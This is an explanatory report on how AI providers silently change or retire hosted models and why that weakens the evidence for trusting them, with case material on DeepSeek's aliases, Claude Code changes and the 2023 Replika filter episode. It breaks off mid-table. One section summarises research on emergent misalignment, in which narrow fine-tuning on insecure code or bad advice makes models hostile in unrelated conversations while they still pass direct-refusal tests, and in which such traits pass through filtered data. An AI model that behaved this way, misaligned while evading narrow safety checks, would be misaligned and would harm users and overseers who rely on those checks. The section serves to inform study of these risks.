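# Silent updates and retirement of AI models: what they mean for long-term reliability

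## What can a provider change in a model that people already use?

Most people who use an advanced AI system use it as a hosted service. A company, the provider, runs the model on computers it controls, and users reach the model over the internet through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider can therefore change the model's behaviour, or stop offering the model, while people are relying on it. A silent update is a change in behaviour that the provider does not properly disclose. Retirement ends access to the model. Both affect how far people, businesses and public bodies can depend on such a system for years, when much of their confidence in it comes from watching how it has behaved so far.

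### Hosted models and their weights

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. To answer a request, the provider's computers convert the text into numbers and use the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. They pick a fragment, add it to the text and repeat the calculation. The weights stay on the provider's computers, and only the request and the answer travel over the network.

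Many providers keep their weights secret because training is expensive and a copy would let a rival offer the same model. Large models are also hard for users to run themselves. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports that its V4-Flash model has 284 billion weights, which at two bytes each would fill about 568 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer holds in memory. DeepSeek (2026) published the V4 weights for anyone to download. A firm that runs the downloaded files on its own machines has a copy that nobody else can alter, whereas a firm that calls the same model through DeepSeek's API gets whatever DeepSeek is running that day. For this reason, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what providers disclose after release, treats silent updates as a problem of hosted models.

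A provider's model often reaches people through a deployer, a company that builds a product or process on it. An insurer, for instance, might use a model to sort claims. When the provider changes that model, the change also affects the insurer's customers, who may not know whose model it is.

### Where a change can happen

Abraham and Bucknall divide changes among three layers: the model, the system around it, and the surface through which people meet it.

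At the model layer, a provider can change the weights by training a finished model further on new examples or on ratings of its answers, which is called post-training. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek replaced the preview of V4-Flash with a version that had the same architecture and size and differed only in its post-training. Users continued to access the model under the same name. In its *Change Log*, DeepSeek claimed that the new version far outscored the preview of its much larger model, V4-Pro, on tests of multi-step computer tasks, so such a change can be large.

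A provider can also compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Going from sixteen bits to four cuts the memory needed to roughly a quarter and usually speeds up the answers, but it introduces rounding errors that can change some of them. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, served OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format and disclosed this. Groq, a competing host, served the same weights at a precision it did not disclose, so customers who request the model by the same name from both companies may get versions that run at different precisions.

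The system layer consists of the components a provider places around the weights. A system prompt is a standing instruction the model receives before the user's text. Safety filters check requests and answers, and a router selects the model or machine that handles each request. The provider also chooses which tools the model may use, such as web search, and how much intermediate reasoning it may write before answering.

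Two changes that Anthropic made to its programming assistant, Claude Code, in the spring of 2026 show how much this layer matters. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March because long pauses made the program look frozen. Users soon complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. On 16 April it added a system-prompt instruction that limited text between tool uses to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, including one on which two models scored 3% worse, and it removed the instruction on 20 April. Neither change altered the models' weights, and developers who called the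 same models through the API were unaffected.

The "serving layer" is everything around the weights that shapes the output: the system prompt, filters, routing, reasoning settings and numerical precision. Quantization is a borderline case. Abraham and Bucknall count it as a change to the model because it changes the stored numbers, but a host can apply it without new training.

At the surface layer, a model's behaviour depends on how the user reaches it. A model may behave differently in a chat application than through the API, and it may be removed from one but stay in the other. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February but left it in the API for the time being. Behaviour can also differ between the provider's own service and another company's. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API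 does not. A provider can also swap models within a conversation. OpenAI used to move paying subscribers to a smaller voice model when they reached their limit for voice conversations, but it has since stopped doing this for its Plus and Pro plans.

### Names, versions and endings

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually identified by a date or version number. An alias is a stable name that the provider can redirect from one snapshot to the next. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), a study of poor practice in software built on language models, gives a typical pair, the alias "gpt-4o" and the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". Version pinning means requesting a snapshot by its own name, so that the model stays the same until the user chooses another.

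Many programmers do not pin the model version. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automatic checker found unpinned model names in 72 of 200 open-source systems that call language models. Some models cannot be pinned. OpenAI offers developers an alias, "chat-latest", for the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI moved it to a newer snapshot on 7 October 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, did so again on 24 November. OpenAI's page for developers, *Chat Latest*, lists no snapshot other than "chat-latest" itself, so developers cannot request a fixed version.

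A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. "claude-sonnet-4-6" has the same form but is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with that generation. Developers can learn the difference only from documentation such as Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. Anthropic also warns there that although a fixed name keeps the weights the same, later changes to the router, the safety filters or the method of choosing words can still cause minor differences in behaviour.

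Deprecation is the provider's notice that it will withdraw a model and that nobody should build on it any longer. Retirement is the date when access ends on a given service. The provider may keep the weights afterwards, and other services may still offer the model. For example, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later by Abraham and Bucknall's count.

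### One name, ten models

DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" shows what a moving name means in practice. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind it in nineteen months.

| Date | Model behind "deepseek-chat" | What DeepSeek reported in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Better at following instructions and at producing structured data |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Better reasoning and role-play |
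| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Merger with the company's separate coding model |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Higher scores in mathematics and coding |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | The new model's name only |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Better reasoning; Chinese prose closer to the style of its reasoning model, R1 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model with two modes; the alias now gives the mode without extended reasoning |
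| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English, fewer stray characters |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | The new model's name only |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | The new model's name only |

A deployer who wrote "deepseek-chat" into a product in May 2024 and never changed the code would have used all ten versions. The updates came at irregular intervals, with V3-0324 staying in place for almost five months and V3.1-Terminus for a week. Some of the changes went well beyond correction. The merger of September 2024, for example, gave people who had chosen a general chat model one partly descended from a programming model. DeepSeek announced each step, but three of the ten entries do not describe the new model's behaviour and refer the reader to other pages for details. None of the ten mentions a task that the new version does worse.

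In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the alias at an eleventh model, V4-Flash, and gave three months' notice that the alias would stop working on 24 July.

The names that replaced it look more specific, but DeepSeek has also changed which models they refer to. "deepseek-v4-flash" first referred to the preview of April 2026, then to the retrained version of 31 July. On 10 September DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and temporarily routed requests for that name to its successor, V4.1-Flash. So a name that includes a version number referred to three models within five months, the last from another generation.

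### When an update counts as silent

Abraham and Bucknall generally define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour toward users, without corresponding public disclosure. When scoring providers, they use a stricter test, which requires the disclosure to link the change to a specific named version and an effective date. If a provider announces only that its assistant has become friendlier, it has disclosed something, but outsiders still cannot tell which model changed or when. Combining the two wordings, a silent update is a change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date.

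The word "materially" is still the weak point. Abraham and Bucknall object that regulators don't say how much change counts as "material change", but their own general definition sets no threshold either.

Changes that people tend to blame on silent updates often have other causes. An announced update can be just as surprising to someone who does not read release notes. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, it kept the name and published a dated notice. DeepSeek also announced its ten releases. A notice gives deployers a date to check against their own records and a reason to test their product again.

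A provider can change a safety filter or a routing rule without telling anyone, while leaving the model's weights as they were. Abraham and Bucknall give this as an example of a silent update under their definition, even though, strictly speaking, the model has not changed.

To users, an accidental fault looks much like a deliberate change. To save time and cost, Anthropic changed Claude Code on 26 March 2026 so that it would discard the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a programming error, it discarded the reasoning again at every later turn. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and corrected it on 10 April. The definition of a silent update does not mention intent, so an undisclosed fault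 technically counts as one. Faults should still be considered separately because they need a different remedy. A duty to disclose changes works only if the provider knows what it has changed, so faults require better testing and someone to notice them.

Providers usually announce retirements months ahead. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Even with ample notice, users lose the system and whatever experience of it had justified trusting it. A retirement can also become a substitution, as with "deepseek-v4-flash". If the old name stops working, a deployer's software fails and somebody investigates, but if the provider forwards the name to a newer model, the software keeps running on a model the deployer may never have tested.

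### Why providers make changes

Providers make some changes for reasons that users share. DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus because users had reported that V3.1 mixed Chinese with English and produced odd characters. A customer pinned to V3.1 would have kept those faults. Safety is a stronger reason to change a model. If a provider learns that a model gives dangerous help, or that a filter fails, keeping the old version available for stability leaves the danger in place.

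Providers make many other changes to reduce costs or increase speed. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort to shorten waiting times and help subscribers stay within their usage limits. DeepSeek claimed that its October 2026 version of V4.1-Flash finished tasks sooner and with shorter answers, which makes it cheaper to use.

Computing capacity is also limited, and each old model a provider keeps running takes up machines that could serve a newer one. In August 2026, DeepSeek set its off-peak prices at half the peak rate to spread demand over the day. Maintaining many versions also takes work and makes it harder for customers to choose. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI gave better reliability and an easier choice of model as its reasons for withdrawing a group of older snapshots in April 2026. Providers have some discretion in these decisions. DeepSeek had planned to end API access to V4-Pro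 in mid-September 2026 but kept it going because users asked.

Competition leads providers to release new versions more often. When DeepSeek updated "deepseek-chat" in June 2024, it reported that the model's win rate against an early snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4 had risen from 41.6% to 68.3%. Existing customers who use an alias all receive a gain like that on the day of release, including those who would rather have kept the model they had tested.

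## Why does changing a model weaken the evidence for trusting it?

A customer may have good reason to prefer a model they have already tested. An organisation that gives an AI system a role lasting years bases much of its confidence on the system's track record, meaning the cases the system has handled and how they turned out. Once the provider changes the system, that record helps predict how the new version will behave only to the extent that the two are alike, and users rarely know how alike they are. The new version may well be better, but users have less evidence about it.

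Engineers who assess safety-critical machines reason in the same way. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to structured arguments that a machine is safe enough, says that testing supports a reliability claim about software only if it was done on the same version. For machine-learning components, the guide considers it probably infeasible to reuse data from earlier versions, because nobody can explain the models well enough. In a conventional program, an engineer can often read the changed lines and argue that the rest works as before. But retraining a model can change many weights at once, and no list shows which abilities this affected.

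### How much evidence a track record holds

Suppose an insurer uses a hosted model to sort 20 claims a day, and its staff have found no serious error in the first 3,000. The true error rate may still be above zero, since a model that errs once in 10,000 claims would probably have produced the same clean record. If each claim independently has a chance p of a serious error, the chance of 3,000 claims without one is (1 − p)^3000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than that. More generally, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n cases without an error is about 3/n, which statisticians call the "rule of three". The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

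At 20 claims a day, the insurer needs 150 days to collect 3,000 cases. If the provider replaces the model every 60 days and none of the old record carries over, the insurer never has more than 1,200 cases on the current model, and the bound never falls below 0.25%. This would still be true after ten years and 73,000 claims without a serious error.

Discarding the whole record is too strict when the new model resembles the old one. Suppose the provider changes the model on day 150 and the insurer counts each old case as a fifth of a new one. The 3,000 old cases then count as 600, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The insurer needs another 2,400 clean cases, or 120 days, to bring the bound back to 0.1%.

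The one-fifth weight is an assumption made for the example, and a real user would have to justify their own. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a cautious Bayesian method for this problem, in which the assessor starts from a stated prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Littlewood and colleagues note that engineers have long used the failure history of older systems to assess new ones, typically for purely mechanical equipment, and that software makes this harder.

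The calculation also assumes that every claim has the same chance of error, that future claims will resemble past ones, and that staff notice every serious error. A single error in 3,000 cases would raise the bound to about 0.16%. Independence is also doubtful, because 200 claims from one storm may all test the same ability and so count for less than 200 unrelated claims. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, notes that assessors can't be certain such assumptions hold in practice, and derives conservative bounds for assessors who doubt them.

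Even if nothing changes, a track record can't practically establish a very low error rate. To bound the rate at one in a million, the insurer would need three million clean claims, or about 410 years of work. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Establishing a very low accident rate by road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles, so they propose combining the test results with what engineers know about the design before testing begins. A user of a hosted model seldom has such knowledge and so has to rely more on the track record.

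### Better on average, worse on some cases

If the new model were at least as good as the old one on every case, the old record would carry over in full. A higher average score does not establish this. Suppose an update raises the number of correct answers on 1,000 cases from 900 to 920. The change could come about as follows:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
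| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The 30 cases that went from right to wrong are negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on computer vision, defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips, which is 3% here. Suppose experienced staff have learned where the old model fails, so they check those 100 cases and accept the other 900 unread. They caught all of the old model's errors, but after the update they miss 30, even though the model has improved, because the new errors are among the cases they accept unread.

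*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea that an update should be compatible with what users have learned. In its example, a doctor works for a year with a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital, and she learns that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on this group. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may now make wrong decisions about some elderly patients.

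Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with paid online workers in a simple game. An AI assistant labelled objects as defective or not, and workers could either accept the label or work out the true answer for no reward. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would break even. To earn money, workers had to learn where the assistant failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. The teams of worker and assistant did better when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but when it made the assistant fail on kinds of objects it had previously labelled correctly, they did worse than teams whose assistant had not improved.

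Scores stabilised again once the workers had learned the new pattern. However, the workers found out after every round of the game whether they had decided well, and people in many real jobs don't get feedback that quickly. An insurer may learn only months later that it wrongly rejected a claim, and by then the provider may have changed the model again.

The same paper measured how often models stay correct on the same cases after ordinary retraining. The researchers trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital. The larger training set improved every classifier, but the new versions got right only 40% to 76% of the cases the old versions had got right. A classifier trained on 200 examples is crude, so these figures are probably worse than a mature product would show. The researchers also added a penalty for new errors to the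 training objective. Up to a point, this preserved more of the old correct answers with little loss of accuracy, but beyond that accuracy suffered.

Later, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted the penalty to individual users, and the benefits varied widely between them. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found negative flips when developers moved products built on language models to a newer base model. Their training method reduced the flips by up to 40%, for example between the first and second versions of Meta's Llama model. They also argue that consistency matters even when both versions are wrong, because users learn to cope with familiar mistakes.

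### How common negative flips are

A language model can answer the same question differently on each attempt, so a single change from a right answer to a wrong one may be due to chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times and used a test from clinical psychology that separates real change in a patient from measurement error. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the average score rose by 1.6 percentage points, while performance got reliably better on about 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Between two versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, the average rose by 2.8 points, while performance improved on 15.3% of the questions and worsened on 12.7%.

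The losses fell mainly on questions that the old version had answered well. Cacioli removed the questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Of the remaining questions, Llama 3 had answered 187 correctly at least eight times in ten. Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 of these and reliably better on none. Part of this pattern is a statistical effect, since a score near the maximum has little room to rise. For Qwen, the number of questions with worse results was also no higher than randomly relabelling the two versions could produce. But the statistical effect doesn't explain why the models declined in different subjects, with Llama 3.1 getting worse at physics and the newer Qwen at law.

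Those models are small, but Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, studied three of OpenAI's large commercial models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested each model 50 times on 900 questions covering specialist knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions. They counted a question as changed only if the difference was statistically significant and the chance of a correct answer had moved by at least 20 percentage points. They compared three pairs of models on three tests, and the average score rose in six of the nine comparisons. In each of those six, the newer model did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. When they shuffled the version labels to see what chance alone would produce, the method found almost no reliable changes.

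Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes across the nine comparisons. A user who tried each question once on the old model and once on the new one would struggle to see these changes and could not have established that any of them were reliable.

Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and most routine tasks are easier, so these percentages don't apply directly to everyday work. Even so, the insurer's bound of 0.1% would be false if more than one in a thousand formerly safe claims turned into a serious error, and the measured losses on hard questions run to several in a hundred. An insurer that wants to give its old record real weight therefore has to test the new version on its own cases before switching.

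It would help users to know in advance which correct answers an update is likely to turn wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in five updates of small, downloadable models. One candidate was the old model's confidence, since less confident answers might be the first to turn wrong. Sheng and Lu measured how often this signal ranked an answer that turned wrong as riskier than one that stayed correct, where guessing would score 50%. It scored between 74% and 84% on one set of multiple-choice questions, but between 44% and 64%, close to guessing, on one set of programming tasks. No other signal worked well everywhere.

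Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. In the examples they describe, this produced a clear net gain for only one update, of 1.8 percentage points, because the fallback also discarded correct answers from the new model. The scheme requires the old model to still be running, and many of the signals require access to the model's internal calculations, which users of a hosted service don't have.

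### Changes in conduct that accuracy does not show

Reliability is how often a model gets its task right. A long-term role also depends on the model's values, loosely meaning how it tends to act when it has several options. These tendencies include whether it defers when a person corrects it, whether it tells a customer something unwelcome, and which requests it refuses. An update can change any of them without changing the model's accuracy.

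Even a change in how a model presents its answers can disrupt software that relies on it. Xu and Wu found that the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when small differences in format were allowed. A person reading the answers might not notice the change, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often. In a small manual test reported in *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave several of Anthropic's models a task with missing data. An older model filled in the requested structure, while some newer ones returned it empty on security grounds. The newer behaviour may be safer, but a product built around the old behaviour would stop working.

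A track record is weaker evidence about a model's values than about its accuracy, because situations that test values are rarer. Suppose one claim in 200 puts the insurer's model under pressure to hide a mistake, which would mean about 15 such cases in 3,000 claims. If the model was candid in all 15, the insurer could conclude only that it hides mistakes in less than about 18% of such cases. With a new model every 60 days, there would be only six such cases per model, and that limit would rise to about 39%. An organisation that kept replacing its model could go years without learning much about the current model's candour.

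Even a minor update may cause more than minor changes in a model's behavior. In 2025 Betley and colleagues used fine-tuning, which is post-training on a limited set of examples, to train models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code, including questions about power and society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews this work and explains how a 2026 paper by Betley and colleagues distinguished the effect from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The altered models could still refuse directly harmful requests while behaving worse in broader conversation, so a test made up only of such requests might not reveal the problem.

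Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each trained on one of these subjects, on 168 questions from outside the training topic and collected eight answers per question from each model. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. Most answers were still acceptable, so a user who asked only a few questions could have missed the change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the misbehaviour varied widely between test questions.

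The change to the model can be very small. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes an experiment that produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter. An adapter is an add-on that developers train without changing the original weights, and rank 1 is the smallest size this kind of adapter can have.

Reading the training data may not reveal a harmful change either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

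These experiments used data that was harmful or came from a misaligned model, which a provider would not knowingly use, so they don't show that ordinary updates often have such effects. But they do give reason to doubt that a small change in training means a small change in behaviour. A provider's assurance that an update was minor is therefore weak grounds for relying heavily on the old record, unless the provider has measured the behaviour the user cares about.

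### A frozen model also becomes less reliable

The evidence for trusting a model weakens over time even if the model stays the same. The insurer's calculation assumes that future claims will resemble past ones, but they gradually stop doing so as new products come onto the market, courts reinterpret policies, and fraudsters learn what gets through. After three years, an unchanged model may be applying outdated rules, and its clean record comes from different kinds of claims than the ones it now receives.

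*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for judging AI systems by their costs and risks in use, gives the example of a clinical assistant that runs entirely inside a hospital. The assistant protects patients' privacy well, but it can still be dangerous if the medical evidence it relies on is out of date. Refusing every update to such a system would be a mistake.

The reply is correct, and it means that a model can become less trustworthy even if nobody changes it. But ageing and replacement weaken the evidence in different ways. People can often identify what has changed in the world. When a medical guideline changes, for example, a hospital knows which answers to distrust and from what date. A new model can fail on subjects where nothing in the world has changed, without any event to alert the user.

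Some updates can also be made without changing the model's weights. Abbas and colleagues recommend putting new facts first into documents that the model looks up, where people can inspect, correct or delete them. They would change the weights less often and test the model before and after each change. A hospital could then replace an outdated guideline while keeping the model it knows. Replacing a document still changes the system, and a wrong or badly matched document can cause errors, but the change is much easier to see. If the model itself has a dangerous fault, new documents won't fix it, and the user should accept the loss of evidence that comes with changing the model.

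### Can people trust the provider's process instead?

People trust institutions whose members change. A patient may rely on a hospital for thirty years while nearly all its doctors and nurses leave and others replace them. The patient trusts the way the hospital selects, trains and supervises its staff. Similarly, a user could trust the way a provider builds and tests its models, and a change of model would then matter much less.

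After ten years and 73,000 claims without a serious error, the insurer's arithmetic looks too harsh because it treats the next model as if nothing were known about it. The record is evidence that this provider tends to release models that sort claims safely.

The insurer's record is weaker evidence than the number of claims suggests. For judging whether the next update will be safe, each update counts as one observation, and the insurer has seen only about 60. If none of those 60 models made a serious error while in service, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the chance that the next one will. The bound is much looser with fewer updates. Even if all ten releases behind "deepseek-chat" had been faultless for a particular deployer, they would show only that fewer than about 26% of such updates are harmful. Lowering that bound to 10% would require about 30 clean updates, which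 would take five years at one every 60 days.

Another difference is that hospital staff usually leave a few at a time, and those who stay can correct a newcomer. If one new doctor misreads a certain kind of scan, the others probably don't. An update to a hosted model can replace the system for every user at once, and each copy has the same faults. A provider that selects its models carefully is less likely to release a bad one, but a bad update does far more damage than one bad hire.

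To have good grounds for trusting a provider's process, users would need a complete list of past changes, because a success rate means little if nobody knows how many updates there were. They would also need to know how each update was tested. Abbas and colleagues propose testing every update on a fixed set of cases, which reveals lost abilities, and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions. The results would have to include the cases that got worse, since an average hides them.

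Failures are also informative, particularly how the provider found them and how long that took. The Claude Code word-limit episode is evidence that Anthropic investigates complaints and reverses mistakes, but also that its usual tests can miss a loss of quality.

Someone other than the provider would need to check all this, because the provider gains when its updates look safe. Similarly, Abbas and colleagues note that a company deploying AI has an interest in setting itself loose limits on acceptable failure, so they look to regulators, independent third parties and the people who bear the risk. An outside check still can't cover every use. Chishti and colleagues note that a provider's evaluations cannot anticipate what each application requires. A process that produces excellent general assistants might repeatedly harm one insurer's method of sorting claims. The process can also change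 when experienced staff leave or a competitor's release shortens the time for testing.

Self-driving cars show how evidence about a process can be combined with evidence about a version. Zhao and colleagues studied 51 months of road tests by Waymo, a robotaxi company that updated its software during that time. They analyzed how often human drivers had to take over, using statistical models of how software reliability changes over time. Such a trend spans many versions, so it is evidence about the company's process. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes these trends as useful but insufficient, because reliability can fall as well as rise from one release to the next. Each version still needs some road testing of its own.

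With good evidence about the provider's process, the insurer could justifiably give more weight to the old record after each update. If that weight were three fifths and the provider still replaced the model every 60 days, the bound would eventually settle into a cycle, rising to about 0.17% at each change and falling to 0.1% just before the next.

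## What happened when Replika removed its romantic features in 2023?

In February 2023, the San Francisco company Luka changed its companion app Replika, without warning users, so that the chatbots stopped taking part in erotic role-play, in which user and chatbot write a sexual scene together. An insurer whose provider replaces a model can start a new record the next day, but people who talk to a chatbot for company rely on how it treats them, and starting over doesn't help much if they want the old companion back.

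Replika, launched in 2017, lets users design and name a character and talk with it by text or voice. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023), a Reuters report, said the app had 2 million users, including 250,000 paying subscribers. For $69.99 a year, subscribers could make the character a romantic partner and have voice calls with it. Luka, the company behind the app, promoted erotic role-play and "spicy selfies" in its adverts, according to Vice. Artem Rodichev, Luka's former head of AI, told Tong that the company emphasised sexual content once it realised this helped sell subscriptions. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder and chief executive, denied luring people with promises of sex and said the company had never promised adult content.

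In January 2023, Vice reported that some users had complained of unwanted sexual advances from their Replikas. One man said a chatbot continued a violent sexual scenario after he told it to stop.

### The Italian order and the filters

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante privacy, ordered Luka to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy (*Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*). Media reports of tests had described replies unsuitable for children. The authority found that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people who said they were under age. It also objected that the privacy policy did not explain how Luka used children's data. The order took effect as soon as Luka received it and gave the company 20 days to report on its response. It applied only to Italy and did not require Luka to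 remove erotic role-play.

Users in other countries soon noticed that their chatbots had changed too. When they made a sexual remark, the chatbot changed the subject. PC Gamer dated the first reports to the beginning of February and found no announcement or patch notes about the change. The blogger giovanh wrote in *Replika your money or your wife* (2023) that features had quietly begun to break in January.

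Kuyda's account then posted on Reddit that Luka had added "safety measures and filters", without saying what they were. This was a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's stricter test, which requires a named version and a date. Users got much of their other news from volunteers who ran the forums and claimed to have contacts inside Luka. One of them announced that erotic role-play was dead, but some chatbots soon responded to it again. On 12 February, in a statement quoted by both giovanh and Know Your Meme, Kuyda wrote that the filters were "here to stay" and were necessary to keep the app safe.

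On 24 March, Kuyda reversed the decision, but only for customers who had signed up before 1 February, who could switch back to the earlier version. Tong reported that Kuyda wrote that Luka could make up for the loss only by giving people their partners back "exactly the way they were".

The Italian case lasted longer. In June 2023 the authority suspended its ban on several conditions, including an age check at registration, a new privacy policy and a plan for keeping out under-18s. Nearly two years later, the Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* concluded the investigation and fined Luka €5 million. L'Unione Sarda, an Italian newspaper, reports that Luka was fined because it had not identified a legal basis for its data processing and its privacy policy was inadequate. The fine did not concern how Luka had treated its customers when it removed the feature. The European Data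 Protection Board notes that the authority may also investigate the legal basis for processing data throughout the life of the underlying AI system. Luka's appeal was pending when the authority published its decision.

### How users reacted on Reddit

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024, last revised May 2025), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues treated the removal as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can study by comparing what came before and after. They collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in January and February 2023 in Reddit forums with "replika" in the name. They used software to label each post as positive, negative or neutral, and a word list to find mentions of mental-health problems.

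| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with mental-health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts that mention a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

After the change, negative posts outnumbered positive ones by a wide margin. The gap between their averages was 1.16 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. By contrast, it fell by one point at the same time of year in 2022 and by four points after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates would explain the rise.

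The software's labels are rough. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had marked as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing the Replika altogether. "Joyful" posts also became more common, but many of these made fun of the chatbots' odd behaviour, shared ways around the filters or recalled happier times with them. The researchers also read 100 posts about serious mental-health effects, of which 34 explicitly mentioned the writer's struggles and 32 blamed changes in the Replika for them.

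These figures don't show how common distress was among Replika's users. The people who posted were about 0.2% of the 2 million users Luka claimed, and upset users have more reason to post. The dividing date is also imperfect. News of the Italian ban came out on 3 February, so some of the later posts may be about the ban, and if the filters began in January, some of the earlier posts already reflect them.

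The same researchers ran two surveys on how much the chatbots meant to people. In the first, 101 users from the Reddit forums rated their Replika and seven other relationships for support, satisfaction and closeness. On all three measures, they rated their Replika above a close friend and below only a close family member.

In the second survey, 120 users imagined various things in their lives ceasing to exist. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn their Replika (64.0) more than a favourite brand (46.6, d = 0.57) but less than a pet (74.8, d = 0.45). But they expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app (75.4) as at losing their Replika (74.9). The researchers recruited this group through Replika's official channels with the help of its chief executive. Both surveys probably over-represent devoted users.

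### Identity discontinuity

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the mourning to "identity discontinuity", a user's perception that the companion is no longer the same one. They draw on earlier research into when people think someone, such as a relative with a degenerative brain disease, has become a different person. In that research, changes in morality or personality mattered more than changes in memories or desires.

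This kind of identity depends on what the user perceives, so it may not match the technical facts. Some users felt that their companion had gone, even though Luka described its change as filters, which belong to the serving layer. Conversely, a provider can replace the model behind an alias without a user noticing any difference in character.

To test the idea, the researchers recruited users of companion apps through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and analysed the answers of 320. Each person imagined an update after which their companion either stayed the same or became cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. The researchers told half of each group that they could return to the original companion. The average mourning scores, on a 100-point scale, were:

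| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
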